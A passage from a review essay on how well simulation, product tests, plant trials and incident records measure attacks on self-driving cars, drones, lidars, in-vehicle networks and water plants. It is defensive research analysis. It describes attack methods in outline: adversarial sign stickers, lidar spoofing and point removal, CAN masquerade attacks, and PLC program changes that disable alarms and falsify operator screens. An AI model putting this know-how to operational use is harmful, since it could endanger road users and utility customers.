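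Zero violations in ten runs is consistent with a true violation rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. Deleting detections independently also makes long streaks of misses rarer than they probably are on a road, which makes the car look safer. The result also depends on the driving software. Wang and colleagues re-tested the original attack on YOLO v5 at 35 mph under six combinations of tracker and braking settings. With gentler braking and a tracker that drops a sign after five misses, as in the Autoware driving software, the car ran the sign in half of the runs. The average over all six combinations was 18%, compared with 98% for the redesigned attack.

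Attacks involving pedestrians were more effective than those involving stop signs. An existing attack printed on a T-shirt caused collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, and the redesign raised this to 82%. An attack that scores well in component tests may still fail on the road, but the stop-sign results are not evidence that such attacks are harmless.

The two stop-sign studies share several authors and a simulator, SVL, which its maker no longer supports. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes from a different group and uses a different simulator, CARLA. The researchers attacked three driving programs from a public competition without changing the programs' code. They used one kind of printed patch meant to stop the car and another meant to steer it out of its lane.

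The stopping patches worked on all three programs. The steering patches fooled the learned models, but the cars stayed in their lanes. Two of the programs, TCP and NEAT, have a rule that ignores the model's steering if it points too far from the next GPS waypoint. When Wong and colleagues turned the rule off in TCP, the attack worked. They calculated that this rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. In NEAT, the attack still failed with the rule off, probably because the controller that converts the model's planned path into steering commands smoothed out the error.

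Repeating the same drive with a rule turned off shows which part of the car stopped the attack, which a component test can't show. The protection assumes that the GPS position is genuine, and an attacker who could also falsify it might get past the rule. Wong and colleagues did not give their attacker that ability. They tested only two locations, and as far as they know, no deployed car uses these programs.

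The case for closed-loop tests now seems widely accepted. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues' results as a main reason for testing attacks on real hardware. *Safety2Drive* (2025), a collection of dangerous driving scenarios, supports tests of both perception and complete driving systems.

### What driving and drone simulators leave out

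CARLA is the most common named simulator in the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, used in 45 of the 235 studies. It runs on a game engine. At each step, it moves the vehicles according to a physics model and draws the scene from the viewpoint of the car's cameras. It simulates lidar by casting virtual rays and recording where they hit a surface, and GPS by adding noise to the car's true position. The driving program receives these readings and returns steering, throttle and brake commands, which the simulator uses to compute the next step.

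Drone simulation works in much the same way. PX4 and ArduPilot are open-source autopilot programs that keep a drone stable and on course. Either can run on an ordinary computer connected to a simulator, which calculates the forces from the rotors, gravity and wind. The simulator sends the autopilot simulated gyroscope, accelerometer, barometer and GPS readings, and the autopilot sends back motor commands. Timing matters more than in a car. Zhang and colleagues note that PX4 runs its fastest control loops 400 times a second, so a brief disturbance in the motion sensors can reach the motors almost at once.

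These simulators calculate what a working sensor would report. A security test also needs to know what a sensor reports when someone interferes with it, and that depends on physics the simulators mostly omit:

- To fake a GPS position, an attacker has to match the real satellite signals in frequency, phase and timing, then slowly overpower them. Even then, the precision is often no better than a few metres.
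- To create or remove objects in lidar data, an attacker has to aim timed laser pulses at the sensor. The angle, the distance and the lidar's own timing checks limit how many false points get through.
- To disturb a drone's motion sensors with sound, an attacker has to find a frequency at which their tiny moving parts vibrate. The casing, the mounting and the distance can all weaken the effect.

Testers usually skip these steps and change the data directly. PASS, for instance, alters sensor readings on the bridge between the simulator and the driving software. This is a sensible way to see what would happen if the interference worked, but it assumes that the attacker can produce exactly those readings. Zhang and colleagues doubt that many attackers could. They write that several lidar attacks rely on patterns of false points that researchers optimised in simulation, and that nobody knows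 how reliably a real laser could reproduce them. One GPS attack requires the victim's own lidar data.

Simulated sensor attacks are therefore likely to look stronger than real ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that researchers who measure an attack on real hardware should publish a software model of it, so that others can simulate the attack within realistic limits, such as the number of false points a laser can add. Of the 12 sensor-attack papers from security conferences in their survey, only one had released its code.

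Even a printed patch can be hard to simulate. CARLA's daylight washed out the colours of Wong and colleagues' patches. They couldn't model the effect, so they switched off the lighting on the patch. The stopping attack on TCP failed when they designed the patch without correcting for light and colour. Their successful patches therefore show how the driving programs respond to a well-reproduced image, but not whether a printed patch on a sunny road would look like that image to a car's camera.

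### Public data on drone attacks

Recorded data could help calibrate such simulations, but public recordings of attacks on drones are scarce. *Cyber-Physical Dataset for UAVs Under Normal Operations and Cyber-Attacks*, last updated in December 2023, is one of the few. Its makers say they built it because earlier researchers working on attack detectors for drones had not published their data.

One dataset records a drone flying in a testbed, both normally and under four attacks. The attacks disconnect the drone from its controller, replay old messages, inject false data, or set up an "evil twin", a fake copy of the wireless network. The dataset contains 37 features of the network traffic and 16 of the drone's physical state. Having both is a strength, because few datasets from industrial plants do, and it lets researchers check whether a detector does better with both kinds of data than with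 either alone.

The dataset can't fill the gap in the simulators, because it includes no GPS spoofing and no acoustic interference with the motion sensors. It also comes from a single testbed, so a detector trained on one drone's data may learn patterns specific to that drone. Access is uncertain too, because the makers describe the data as public but several people have asked on the download page how to get it.

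Drone researchers nearly always test the whole aircraft, but outsiders usually can't re-examine the flight afterwards. By contrast, researchers have been able to re-examine the SWaT recordings.

### How closely simulation matches reality

Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two ways a simulator can mislead a tester, both of which occur. It can create false confidence, when the simulated world is easier than the real one and hides real failures, or a false alarm, when a simulated failure would not happen on a road. They cite studies in which failures found in simulation only partly transferred to a physical vehicle, and others in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system. In a security test, the consequences depend on what the tester wants to show. If a sticker attack fails only because the simulator renders the sticker badly, the car looks safer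 than it is.

Shen and colleagues tested how closely simulation matched real driving for one attack. They drove past a ShapeShifter sign 20 times at 10 mph on a closed road, with a phone on the windscreen. They then compared the detector's confidence along each drive with its confidence in a matching simulation. The correlation averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.80, where 1 would mean the two rose and fell exactly together. They judged this sufficient because correlations above 0.5 are conventionally considered strong.

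That conclusion is too generous. Detectors generally become more confident as a sign gets closer, so confidence in the two drives would correlate to some extent even if the sticker had a different effect in each. A constant difference also does not affect the correlation, yet a detector that is always slightly less confident in reality could miss the sign in many more frames. Most importantly, this was a component-level comparison using video recorded on a phone, so it did not test whether a self-driving car would stop.

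Other component results also agree fairly well. The original RP2 paper reported that this stop-sign attack hid the sign in 63.5% of frames outdoors. Wang and colleagues measured 61.0% in a repeat of the outdoor test, and Shen and colleagues got 66.4% in simulation. For printed stickers at least, a good simulator seems to give roughly the right average. But an average is not enough, because, as the tracker example shows, two recordings with the same share of misses can end differently if the misses occur at different points.

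Comparisons of whole vehicles are less common. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 132 compared matching simulated and real results in some way, but only 55 had a reference in which the scene, sensing and vehicle control were all real. Five of those 55 relied on recordings alone. None of the 235 treated localisation as the main part of the gap between simulation and reality, although seven dealt with position estimates in some form. This omission matters for security research because GPS spoofing targets localisation.

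Vehicle-in-the-loop tests and small model cars fall between simulation and full-vehicle tests. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car drives on an empty track and reacts to simulated traffic, which tests real brakes and tyres without endangering pedestrians. Small model cars also provide a physical closed loop at low cost. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that results from model cars do not necessarily apply to full-size vehicles, and they found only one study that examined whether a small vehicle is a valid substitute.

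Most of the findings in this section would have been impractical without simulation, which is the strongest argument for it. A tester would have to drive a real car toward a hidden stop sign hundreds of times, at several speeds and with different trackers, and the car would sometimes enter the junction without stopping. Simulation also lets another group repeat the same drive exactly. No laboratory could have provided real cars for the more than 100 teams that used an early version of PASS in a hacking contest.

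Shen and colleagues add that a practical attack has to work under different lighting, roads and cameras anyway, so it should also work in a simulator. This argument is reasonable for printed stickers but weaker for lasers, radio signals and sound, because the simulator may contain nothing for the attack to act on.

Simulation is most convincing when it compares two versions of the same car, such as one with the GPS rule and one without, because many of the simulator's errors affect both. It is less reliable for estimating how often an attack would succeed on a public road. Such estimates need at least a few of the results to be confirmed on a real vehicle, preferably including some in which the simulated attack failed.

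## Tests on commercial vehicles and sensors

Car makers do not publish the models that recognize traffic signs in their products. An attacker therefore has to design a sticker against a public model and hope that it also works on the hidden one, which researchers call a transfer attack. A few teams have tried such attacks on commercial products and found that tests on academic models overstate some risks and understate others.

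### Stickers on stop signs and speed limits

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Tencent's Keen Security Lab made minor changes to the road that led a Tesla on Autopilot into the wrong lane, according to FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*. Neither result showed whether other makes had the same weakness.

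Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars. The four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but an agreement with the manufacturers prevents the team from naming them. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limit signs, which gives five pairs of car and sign. The team rebuilt the three published sticker attacks that had already transferred between academic models in physical tests, and designed each against two public models, giving 30 combinations of attack, model, car and sign. They drove past each sign three times on an empty rooftop car park and noted whether the dashboard showed it.

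Only two of the 30 combinations worked (6.67%), while the original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%, so the stand-ins had overstated the risk for most cars. Both successes involved the stop sign on the same car, which missed the sign in all three runs. In that case the stand-ins had understated the risk, and one of the two attacks had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original paper.

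The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% is smaller than it looks because the first figure is a model's rate of missed detections and the second is measured over whole approaches to a sign. The difference matters a great deal for cars that keep signs in memory. To test for this, Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign every time. These three kept the sign in memory until they had passed it, whereas a typical academic tracker drops an object within about three seconds.

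With this kind of memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could store it. An attacker who wants to make a false sign appear needs to succeed only once. If the attack works with probability x at each of m such moments, and the moments are independent, then

hiding succeeds with probability xᵐ, and appearing with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

For an attack that works half the time, this gives:

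| Moments when the car could store the sign | Hiding succeeds | Appearing succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 3% | 97% |

When Wang and colleagues used a more detailed version of this formula to rescore the three hiding attacks on six academic models, the average success rate fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. Much of the gap between laboratory and product results may therefore come from how researchers counted successes. For two attacks from one paper, the rescored transfer rate was 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for making one appear. This suggests that older scores understate the risk from false signs, but the team tested only hiding attacks on the four cars, so the 64.2% figure is a calculation.

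Memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car without it also resisted all six stickers, and the car that failed has it.

The slow test speed probably made the attacks look weaker. The team kept to 5 mph, the car park's speed limit. A car takes 13.4 seconds to cover the last 30 metres at that speed, compared with 2.7 seconds at 25 mph. Suppose a sticker has an 80% chance of hiding the sign each second and the car needs one second to store it. By the formula above, the sticker would succeed on 55% of approaches at 25 mph but only 5% at 5 mph. The team also left out SysAdv, the redesigned sticker that did well in simulation, because nobody had shown that it transfers between models. The low success rate therefore applies to older attacks at about 5 mph.

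A symbol missing from the dashboard also does not show that the car would fail to stop. In its announcement, UC Irvine (2025) said that such attacks can make cars ignore road commands, speed, or brake without cause. These effects are plausible in a car that acts on the signs it reads, but the experiment did not measure them.

### Nine lidars

A lidar locates each point by timing the reflection of a laser pulse, so an attacker can send pulses that add a fake object or make a real one disappear. For years, almost all the evidence on these attacks came from a single sensor, the 2016 Velodyne VLP-16.

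In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) examined nine sensors and ran their main measurements on seven. All earlier work on injection attacks had assumed, without demonstrating it, that an attacker can place points in a chosen shape, such as the back of a car. With better optics and electronics, the team did this on the VLP-16, with more than 6,000 false points. Earlier papers had managed about 200, and imitating a car close ahead takes about 2,000, so earlier work had understated what an attacker could do to this sensor.

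The assumption failed on the other sensors. To draw a shape, an attacker must know exactly when the lidar will fire, and newer models either randomise the timing or give their pulses a "fingerprint", a spacing that the returning pulses have to match. Makers added these features mainly to stop neighbouring lidars interfering with each other. Some sensors also fire several beams at once, so a false pulse shifts several points together.

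| Sensor | Year | Obstacle to a chosen shape | Chosen shape possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | 2016 | None | Yes |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | 2017 | Two beams at once | No |
| Velodyne VLS-128 | 2017 | Eight beams at once | Not in main measurements |
| Leddar Pixell | 2019 | Random timing | Not in main measurements |
| Ouster OS1-32 | 2019 | Random timing | No |
| Intel RealSense L515 | 2019 | Random timing | No |
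| Livox Horizon | 2020 | Random timing | No |
| Hesai XT32 | 2020 | Pulse fingerprint | No |
| Robosense Helios 5515 | 2021 | Random timing | No |

The attack therefore worked as published on only one of the seven sensors, the standard stand-in. The others may still be vulnerable to fake objects. When the team applied the measured effects of random timing to five object detectors trained on the same driving data, the attack's average success rate fell from at least 80% to between 16% and 34%. But one of those detector designs, retrained on a different public dataset, nuScenes, reported the fake car every time, however random the timing. To judge the risk, a buyer would need to know how the car's software was trained as well as which lidar it has.

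The best earlier attack for making real objects disappear also depended on predicting the sensor's timing and could not work on the newer models. Sato and colleagues found a removal attack that needs no prediction. In a physical test, it hid five cars from a detector for more than ten seconds. They then put the measured effects into a simulator, where Baidu's Apollo software drove a car at 40 km/h toward a stationary one. If the attack began 18 metres away or more, the moving car crashed in all ten runs with the VLP-16, the VLP-32c and the Helios. It never crashed with the XT32, which uses fingerprinting.

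The OS1-32 lidar may be more vulnerable than it appeared in the tests. The attack affected only 28 points, mainly because the sensor uses an unusual wavelength and the team had no matching laser. The study also did not test lidars that work at 1,550 nanometres or Waymo's own sensors, which are not for sale.

Fingerprinting did less well against the improved attack in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025), which still removed more than 96% of the points in the targeted area on three commercial lidars. The paper also showed that distance and speed give less protection than older tests implied. Earlier attacks on moving vehicles had worked at no more than 5 km/h and 15 metres. The new equipment could follow a car travelling at 60 km/h from 110 metres away, and its removal attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time until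 the car was 20 metres from the obstacle, roughly the car's braking distance.

Strengthening the fingerprint with more pulses would shorten the lidar's range, because eye safety limits the total laser power and each pulse would have to be weaker. Splitting each measurement into four pulses would roughly halve the range. In the earlier study, Sato and colleagues recommended random timing because it does not reduce range and helps against both kinds of attack.

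The follow-up also included a physical crash, in which a research vehicle running the Autoware driving software hit a mock car that it had failed to detect. Sato and colleagues ran this test at 5 km/h to avoid damage, and the vehicle used the 2017 VLP-32c sensor. No single test therefore combined the high speed, the newer sensors and the self-driving software, and none used a commercial self-driving car.

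Other recent studies have widened the range of attacks. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) used false lidar points to make a vehicle miscalculate its own position, including in cities and indoors, where older attacks often failed. Its proposed defence compares the lidar's estimate with readings from motion sensors that most such vehicles already carry. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) found that deliberate radio interference can disrupt lidars that have passed strict tests of electromagnetic compatibility. Those tests cover accidental interference, so passing them is evidence of safety more than of security. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors instead of lasers, but tested the attack on only one family of lidars, in dry weather and at low speed.

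### Recordings from inside a car

The small computers in a car, called electronic control units (ECUs), exchange messages over a shared network, the Controller Area Network (CAN). One ECU might broadcast the car's speed 20 times a second. CAN does not check who sent a message, so an intruder with access to the network can broadcast a false speed. Researchers build attack detectors for CAN and test them on recorded messages, as they do for industrial plants.

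*A comprehensive guide to CAN IDS data* (Verma, Bridges and colleagues, 2024) examined the six public datasets that preceded its own. Nearly all the real attacks in these recordings were crude. The true ECU keeps broadcasting during the attack, and the simplest way to override it is to flood the network with false messages. If an intruder adds 1,000 false speed messages a second to the usual 20, a program that only counts messages will detect the attack. A more careful intruder sends one false message after each true one, which raises the count to 40. In a masquerade attack, the intruder silences the true ECU and sends false messages at its normal rate. The count stays at 20, so a detector has to identify the attack from the contents of the messages.

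A detector that scores 99% on flooding attacks may therefore miss the attacks that matter most, so people using the older datasets would have underestimated the risk to a car that relies on it.

| Dataset | Source | Attacks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIDS (2017) | One car | Real | No labels on the injected messages |
| Survival Analysis (2018) | Three cars | Real floods | At most 90 seconds of normal data per car |
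| Car-Hacking (2018) | One car | Real floods | Nobody was driving during the attacks |
| SynCAN (2019) | Software | Simulated | No real vehicle |
| TU Eindhoven (2019) | Two cars, one bench rig | Almost all simulated | Altered message times |
| CrySyS (2020) | Real driving | Program for adding attacks | Unknown effect on a car |
| ROAD (2020) | One car | 20 real recordings, 13 edited | One undisclosed car |

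The normal data in the Car-Hacking dataset come from a moving car and the attack data from one that nobody was driving, so a detector could score well by recognising whether the car was being driven rather than whether it was under attack. The dataset also contains unexplained gaps, some about 50 minutes long. Verma and colleagues advise against using it even to test simple detectors, yet it seemed to be the most widely used dataset in the field. *AI-Enabled Hardware-in-the-Loop Validation for Automotive Cybersecurity*, a review from September 2026, still lists it among the most widely used.

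For their ROAD dataset, Verma and colleagues put a car from the mid-2010s on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place, so they could attack the car while someone drove it and check what each attack did. When they sent conflicting wheel speeds, the accelerator stopped working, and in some cases the driver had to restart the car. Random messages moved the seats. ROAD also has about three hours of normal driving, including unusual events such as a door opening while the car was moving, which are useful for measuring false alarms.

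Simulated attacks can't show whether a car would have acted on the false messages. Verma and colleagues cite two well-known attacks by Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek. A Toyota Prius braked when it received a flood of false collision warnings. A Jeep Cherokee detected the conflicting messages and switched its collision system off, so Miller and Valasek first had to stop the real sender from transmitting. A dataset that assumes the car acts on false messages can therefore overstate the harm from a crude attack and understate how hard a subtle one is to detect.

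ROAD only partly closes the gap. Its 13 masquerade recordings are copies of real recordings with the true messages deleted afterwards, so detecting an attack in both versions doesn't count as detecting two independent attacks. The false messages did affect the car, but nobody silenced an ECU.

### Limits of testing closed products

Wang and colleagues can't explain why one car failed because they had no access to its software. They suggest that its maker may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, or may be slow to adopt newer models. In the simulated drives, researchers could switch off one rule and see whether it had stopped the attack. Without that option, a tester can't tell whether a sticker failed because of a sound defence or because a setting happened to block it.

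Some product tests do identify why an attack succeeds. USENIX's *VehicleSec '25 Demo and Poster Session* (2025) lists a marine autopilot that installed tampered software because it never checked where an update came from. That flaw was in ordinary software, though, where a missing check is much easier to identify than a weakness in a learned model.

Results also go out of date. In the lidar work, a better attack overturned a reassuring result within about two years, and a manufacturer can change a car's behaviour with a software update. Wang and colleagues informed the makers of all four cars, but their account of the disclosure includes no replies. Because the vulnerable model is secret, its owners can't find out whether the maker has fixed the flaw. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which produced ROAD, also bars its researchers from naming their car. Withholding a car's name protects owners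 from copycat attacks, but it also prevents anyone else from repeating the test on the same product.

Small samples are also a problem. A sticker that fools a car on half of all approaches has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row, and three failures in three runs are consistent with a true success rate as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues argue that a few more runs would probably have changed nothing, since the results never varied within a combination. The 84 failures across 28 combinations make it unlikely that many of these stickers usually work, but they are weak evidence about any single sticker on any single car. More runs were hard to arrange because three runs per sign already took over two hours per car, and the light would have changed.

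Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too generous because it includes every car sold by five brands, although the team tested just one model from each of four of them.

Few groups do this work. Qi Alfred Chen of UC Irvine is an author of the traffic-sign study, both large lidar studies and the two stop-sign studies in simulation. Agreement among these studies is therefore weaker support than agreement among independent laboratories would be. The lidar team published its data and hardware designs and named every sensor, so others can try to repeat the lidar studies.

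There is even less evidence for robots. Gadget Review's *Researchers Show Self-Driving Cars Can Be Tricked by a Simple Printed Sign* describes tests at UC Santa Cruz in which printed instructions misled a small robotic car in 92.5% of trials. It also raises the objection that production cars combine several kinds of sensor. This objection is stronger for obstacles, which a lidar or radar can also detect, than for traffic signs. Wang and colleagues found that 13 leading car brands offer sign recognition, and 12 of them mention only the camera as its source.

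Manufacturers could run larger tests than any university, but they can't test everything. United Nations Regulation 155 requires a risk assessment of the whole vehicle before a new type of car can be approved. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) considers it economically unrealistic to test every electronic control unit against every physical attack, so assessors have to rate many attacks without testing them. The paper compares three common methods for rating attacks on a car's chips. Two cap the rating regardless of how the chip is built, and the third depends heavily on inputs unrelated to the chip.

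## Evidence from running plants and deployed fleets

Records from working plants and taxi fleets in service are the most realistic evidence available, because nobody arranges the conditions. Even in tests on commercial cars, researchers choose the road sign, the speed and the attack. The records are scarce, however, and usually kept for purposes other than research.

### Detectors connected to a working plant

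Researchers can connect a detector to live readings from the SWaT testbed, which purifies about five gallons of water a minute. In *Challenges in Machine Learning based approaches for Real-Time Anomaly Detection*, Ahmed, Raman and Mathur (2020) describe the problems they had when they did this with learned detectors.

One of their models predicted the readings of a pH sensor. A detector of this kind raises an alarm when the residual, the difference between the predicted and actual readings, is unusual. The model followed the sensor closely on the training data, but its residuals on the live plant were radically different, mainly because the pH of the incoming water had changed. The detector was supposed to treat this kind of deviation as an attack. A level sensor would not have this problem, since its readings don't depend on whether the water is clean or dirty.

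Another fault arose because the detectors were designed for readings at regular intervals. The server that collected the readings was sometimes busy, so the intervals varied and the detectors did not perform as expected. This fault could not have shown up in a stored file with one row per second.

Recordings also leave out some normal plant behaviour. Several backup pumps never run in the SWaT training data, so a detector may mistake the first start of one for an attack. If the engineer in the village later raises the tank's upper set point from 4 metres to 4.3, a model that learned that the pump stops at 4 will trigger an alarm whenever the tank fills. Ahmed and colleagues write that such changes to settings make the old model useless, and that equipment wear also forces retraining.

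Counting false alarms is difficult because a detector may flag a real fault, such as a sticking valve, rather than an attack. The detectors tested on SWaT generally could not distinguish faults from attacks or show where in the plant the problem began.

Ahmed and colleagues propose testing a detector on site before relying on it, by altering live readings to imitate attacks. The test uses the plant's current behaviour, but if only the detector receives the altered readings, the PLC does not react to them and the test is not closed-loop.

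There is no accepted standard for how well a detector must perform before a city depends on it. Ahmed and colleagues suggest a detection rate of at least 99% and less than one false alarm in six months. The detector in the earlier base-rate example, which raises 86 false alarms a day, would raise about 15,800 in six months.

Proving that a detector meets this standard would be harder still. By the rule of three, it would have to run for about 18 months without a false alarm to show at 95% confidence that it raises fewer than one every six months. To show a 99% detection rate at the same confidence, it would have to catch 299 independent attacks without a miss. SWaT has 36 attacks and four and a half days of normal test readings, far too little for either test. Retraining also changes the detector being tested, as a software update does with a car, so a plant that retrains every year would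 never complete the 18 months.

The paper lists 14 such challenges but does not count the false alarms in live operation, so it shows how detectors fail but not how often. SWaT is also a testbed, and a city's waterworks would add seasonal demand, maintenance crews and operators who have duties besides investigating alarms.

### What incident reports contain

Real intrusions provide evidence of attacks that researchers cannot stage on a live system. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory written with CISA and five other agencies, is the official account of one campaign. It was published in April and updated in July.

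The intruders looked for internet-reachable PLCs and connected to them with the manufacturers' programming software. They copied the project file, which holds a controller's program and settings, and then changed or deleted parts of the program. At one site they left most of the program working but added instructions that overrode the ones keeping the process within safe limits. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, and the intruders falsified data on operators' screens. In the village, this would be like removing the instruction to stop the pump at four metres, switching off the high-water alarm and showing the operator a steady three metres.

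This is a useful account for an engineer who wants to protect a plant. For someone who wants to test a detector, most of what matters is missing:

| What a detector test needs | What the advisory contains |
|---|---|
| Sensor readings before and during an attack | None |
| The moment the process began to deviate | None; the disruptions date from at least March 2026 |
| The component attacked in each case | Four families of PLC, not matched to victims |
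| Captured network traffic | 21 internet addresses and the months when the attackers used them |
| The number of attacks | No figure for 2026 |

The agencies wrote the advisory to help other owners find the intruders and shut them out, and addresses and techniques are enough for that. They ask victims to report the time and place, the type of activity and equipment, the number of people affected and a contact, but not sensor readings. Some victims may have little to send anyway, since the agencies have to urge owners to turn on logging in their modems. If a utility stores the same readings that its screens display, an attack that falsifies the display could also falsify the stored data.

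News reports describe the consequences of attacks. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in some towns the attackers affected water pressure and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* describes an incident at an Israeli food producer unusually well. An intruder switched the valves of a refrigeration system to manual and held them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week on the rebuild. An engineer could simulate the attack from this description, but nobody could check the simulated readings against the real ones.

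Incident reports are much better at showing which attacks to stage. The SWaT researchers tampered with messages, but the 2026 intruders rewrote the PLC's program, so the harmful commands came from the genuine controller. A detector that looks for forged messages might not flag them. Researchers could load a similarly altered program into the same make of PLC on a hardware-in-the-loop rig, then record and label the results.

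WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) summarises an August notice from five agencies about attackers probing Siemens PLCs with AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. Such scripts could also be used to test detectors, but a dataset in which all harmless traffic comes from one familiar monitoring program could make them look easier to spot than they are.

It would also help to learn from these reports how often attacks happen, because the value of an alarm depends heavily on that base rate. But the reports support a wide range of rates, depending on what counts as an attack. Help Net Security reports that the security company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices at 14,426 internet addresses between September and November 2025. The attempts to write data, which could change a process, all came from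 one machine. Kaspersky's review of the second quarter of 2026 covers roughly forty incidents at industrial organisations, of which only a handful reached machinery.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Crash records for driverless cars are far more complete. US regulators require companies such as Waymo to report any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury. Waymo compares its reports with police records of human driving and identifies the reports it used so that others can repeat the analysis. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver.

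| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Over the whole distance, the first row comes to about 182 injury crashes for Waymo and 1,023 for human drivers. The human benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the same cities, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most.

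Waymo also adjusted the human injury rate upward, because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%, so the conclusion does not depend on it. The airbag figures have no such correction and show the same 82% reduction.

The size of the advantage depends on the city. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in San Francisco but 65% fewer in Los Angeles, mostly because the human rate is much higher in San Francisco. An Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, described in Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), provides some independent support. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers overall, but a higher rate than human drivers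 in Austin. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a longer period and use a different measure, so the two results can both be right.

This is strong evidence that the cars cause less injury than human drivers on the streets where they operate. The evidence on deaths is weaker because, although the distance is close to RAND's 275 million death-free miles, Waymo's table combines deaths with serious injuries. The record also averages over several years of driving. Quartz (2026) reports over 220 million miles through March, which implies that roughly 50 million were driven in the next three months. Any software introduced that spring therefore has a record of far fewer miles than the total.

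The record contains very little evidence about deliberate attacks. Waymo sorts crashes by what collided with what, so a crash caused by a laser aimed at a lidar could appear as an ordinary rear-end collision. An attack that made a car stop in the road without hitting anything would not appear in these crash rates. The miles driven provide some weak evidence about casual tampering, because anyone in five large urban areas could have put a sticker on a sign, and the cars' injury rate stayed low. But that rate reflects who was there and what they tried, and a new attack could change both.

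Cars in a fleet may also all fail in the same way because they run the same software, whereas human drivers make their mistakes more or less independently. Waymo estimates that its cars have avoided 841 injury crashes. An attacker who compromised the whole fleet at once and caused 841 injury crashes would cancel that benefit in a day, and the fleet's earlier crash record would not have revealed the risk.

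### Project Watershed 250

A pilot in Texas could in principle produce better security evidence from real utilities. Project Watershed 250 began on 31 August 2026 and is due to run for six months. Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) describes it as a way to bring free cybersecurity and AI tools to water systems short of resources. *‘Watershed 250’ test program in Texas looks to private sector* (Starks, 2026) reports that a dozen companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and Dragos, described their contributions at the launch. These include red teaming, in which hired specialists attack a utility's defences to find weak points. Sean Cairncross, the White House's cyber director, said the aim was to "find out what works".

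It is not clear how anyone will judge the pilot's results. Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot* promises assessments, repairs and a map of needs and vulnerabilities across the sector. Encouragingly, it invites applied research partners to get in touch, but it includes no measure of success or commitment to release data. Starks's report of the launch mentions neither. The announcements also do not specify whether the red teams may access the controllers or must stop at the office network.

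Counting real attacks on the participants would not show whether the new tools work, because too few attacks succeed. Suppose 50 utilities join, and in any six months one utility in 500 suffers a successful attack. Even if the tools did nothing, there would be a 90% chance (0.998⁵⁰) that none of the 50 was hit. A red team could instead try to reach a controller at every utility before the tools go in and again afterwards. A fall from 20 successes to 5 would be evidence that the tools help, though some of the improvement might be due to alarm over the summer's attacks. Giving half the utilities the tools three months later than the rest would help to separate the two effects.

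Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems, and those that volunteer may differ from the rest. The least protected may have no one with time to apply. The Biden administration tried to require cybersecurity audits, which would have reached utilities that do not volunteer, but the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew the rule after several states challenged it in court.

### Attacks missing from the record

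The 2026 intruders disabled alarms and falsified screens, two of the main ways an operator would learn of an attack. The agencies know of the disruptions through contact with victims, so the advisory can describe only attacks that somebody noticed. It dates the disruptions from at least March 2026 but links seven internet addresses to the attackers from January 2025. The attackers may have spent those 14 months preparing, or they may have been inside systems whose owners never found out.

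This can badly distort a detector's apparent performance. If a utility learns of attacks only through its detector, its records contain only attacks that the detector caught. The detector's recall on those records is 100%, however many attacks it missed.

Owners do not disclose every attack they discover, which skews the public record further. Suppose that 20 of 100 attacks visibly disrupt the water supply and the other 80 only copy a controller's program. Owners discover 90% of the disruptive attacks and disclose half of those, but they discover only 10% of the copying attacks and disclose a quarter of those. The public record would then contain nine disruptive attacks and two copying attacks. Researchers who used it to choose attacks for a dataset would stage mostly disruptions, as dataset makers already do.

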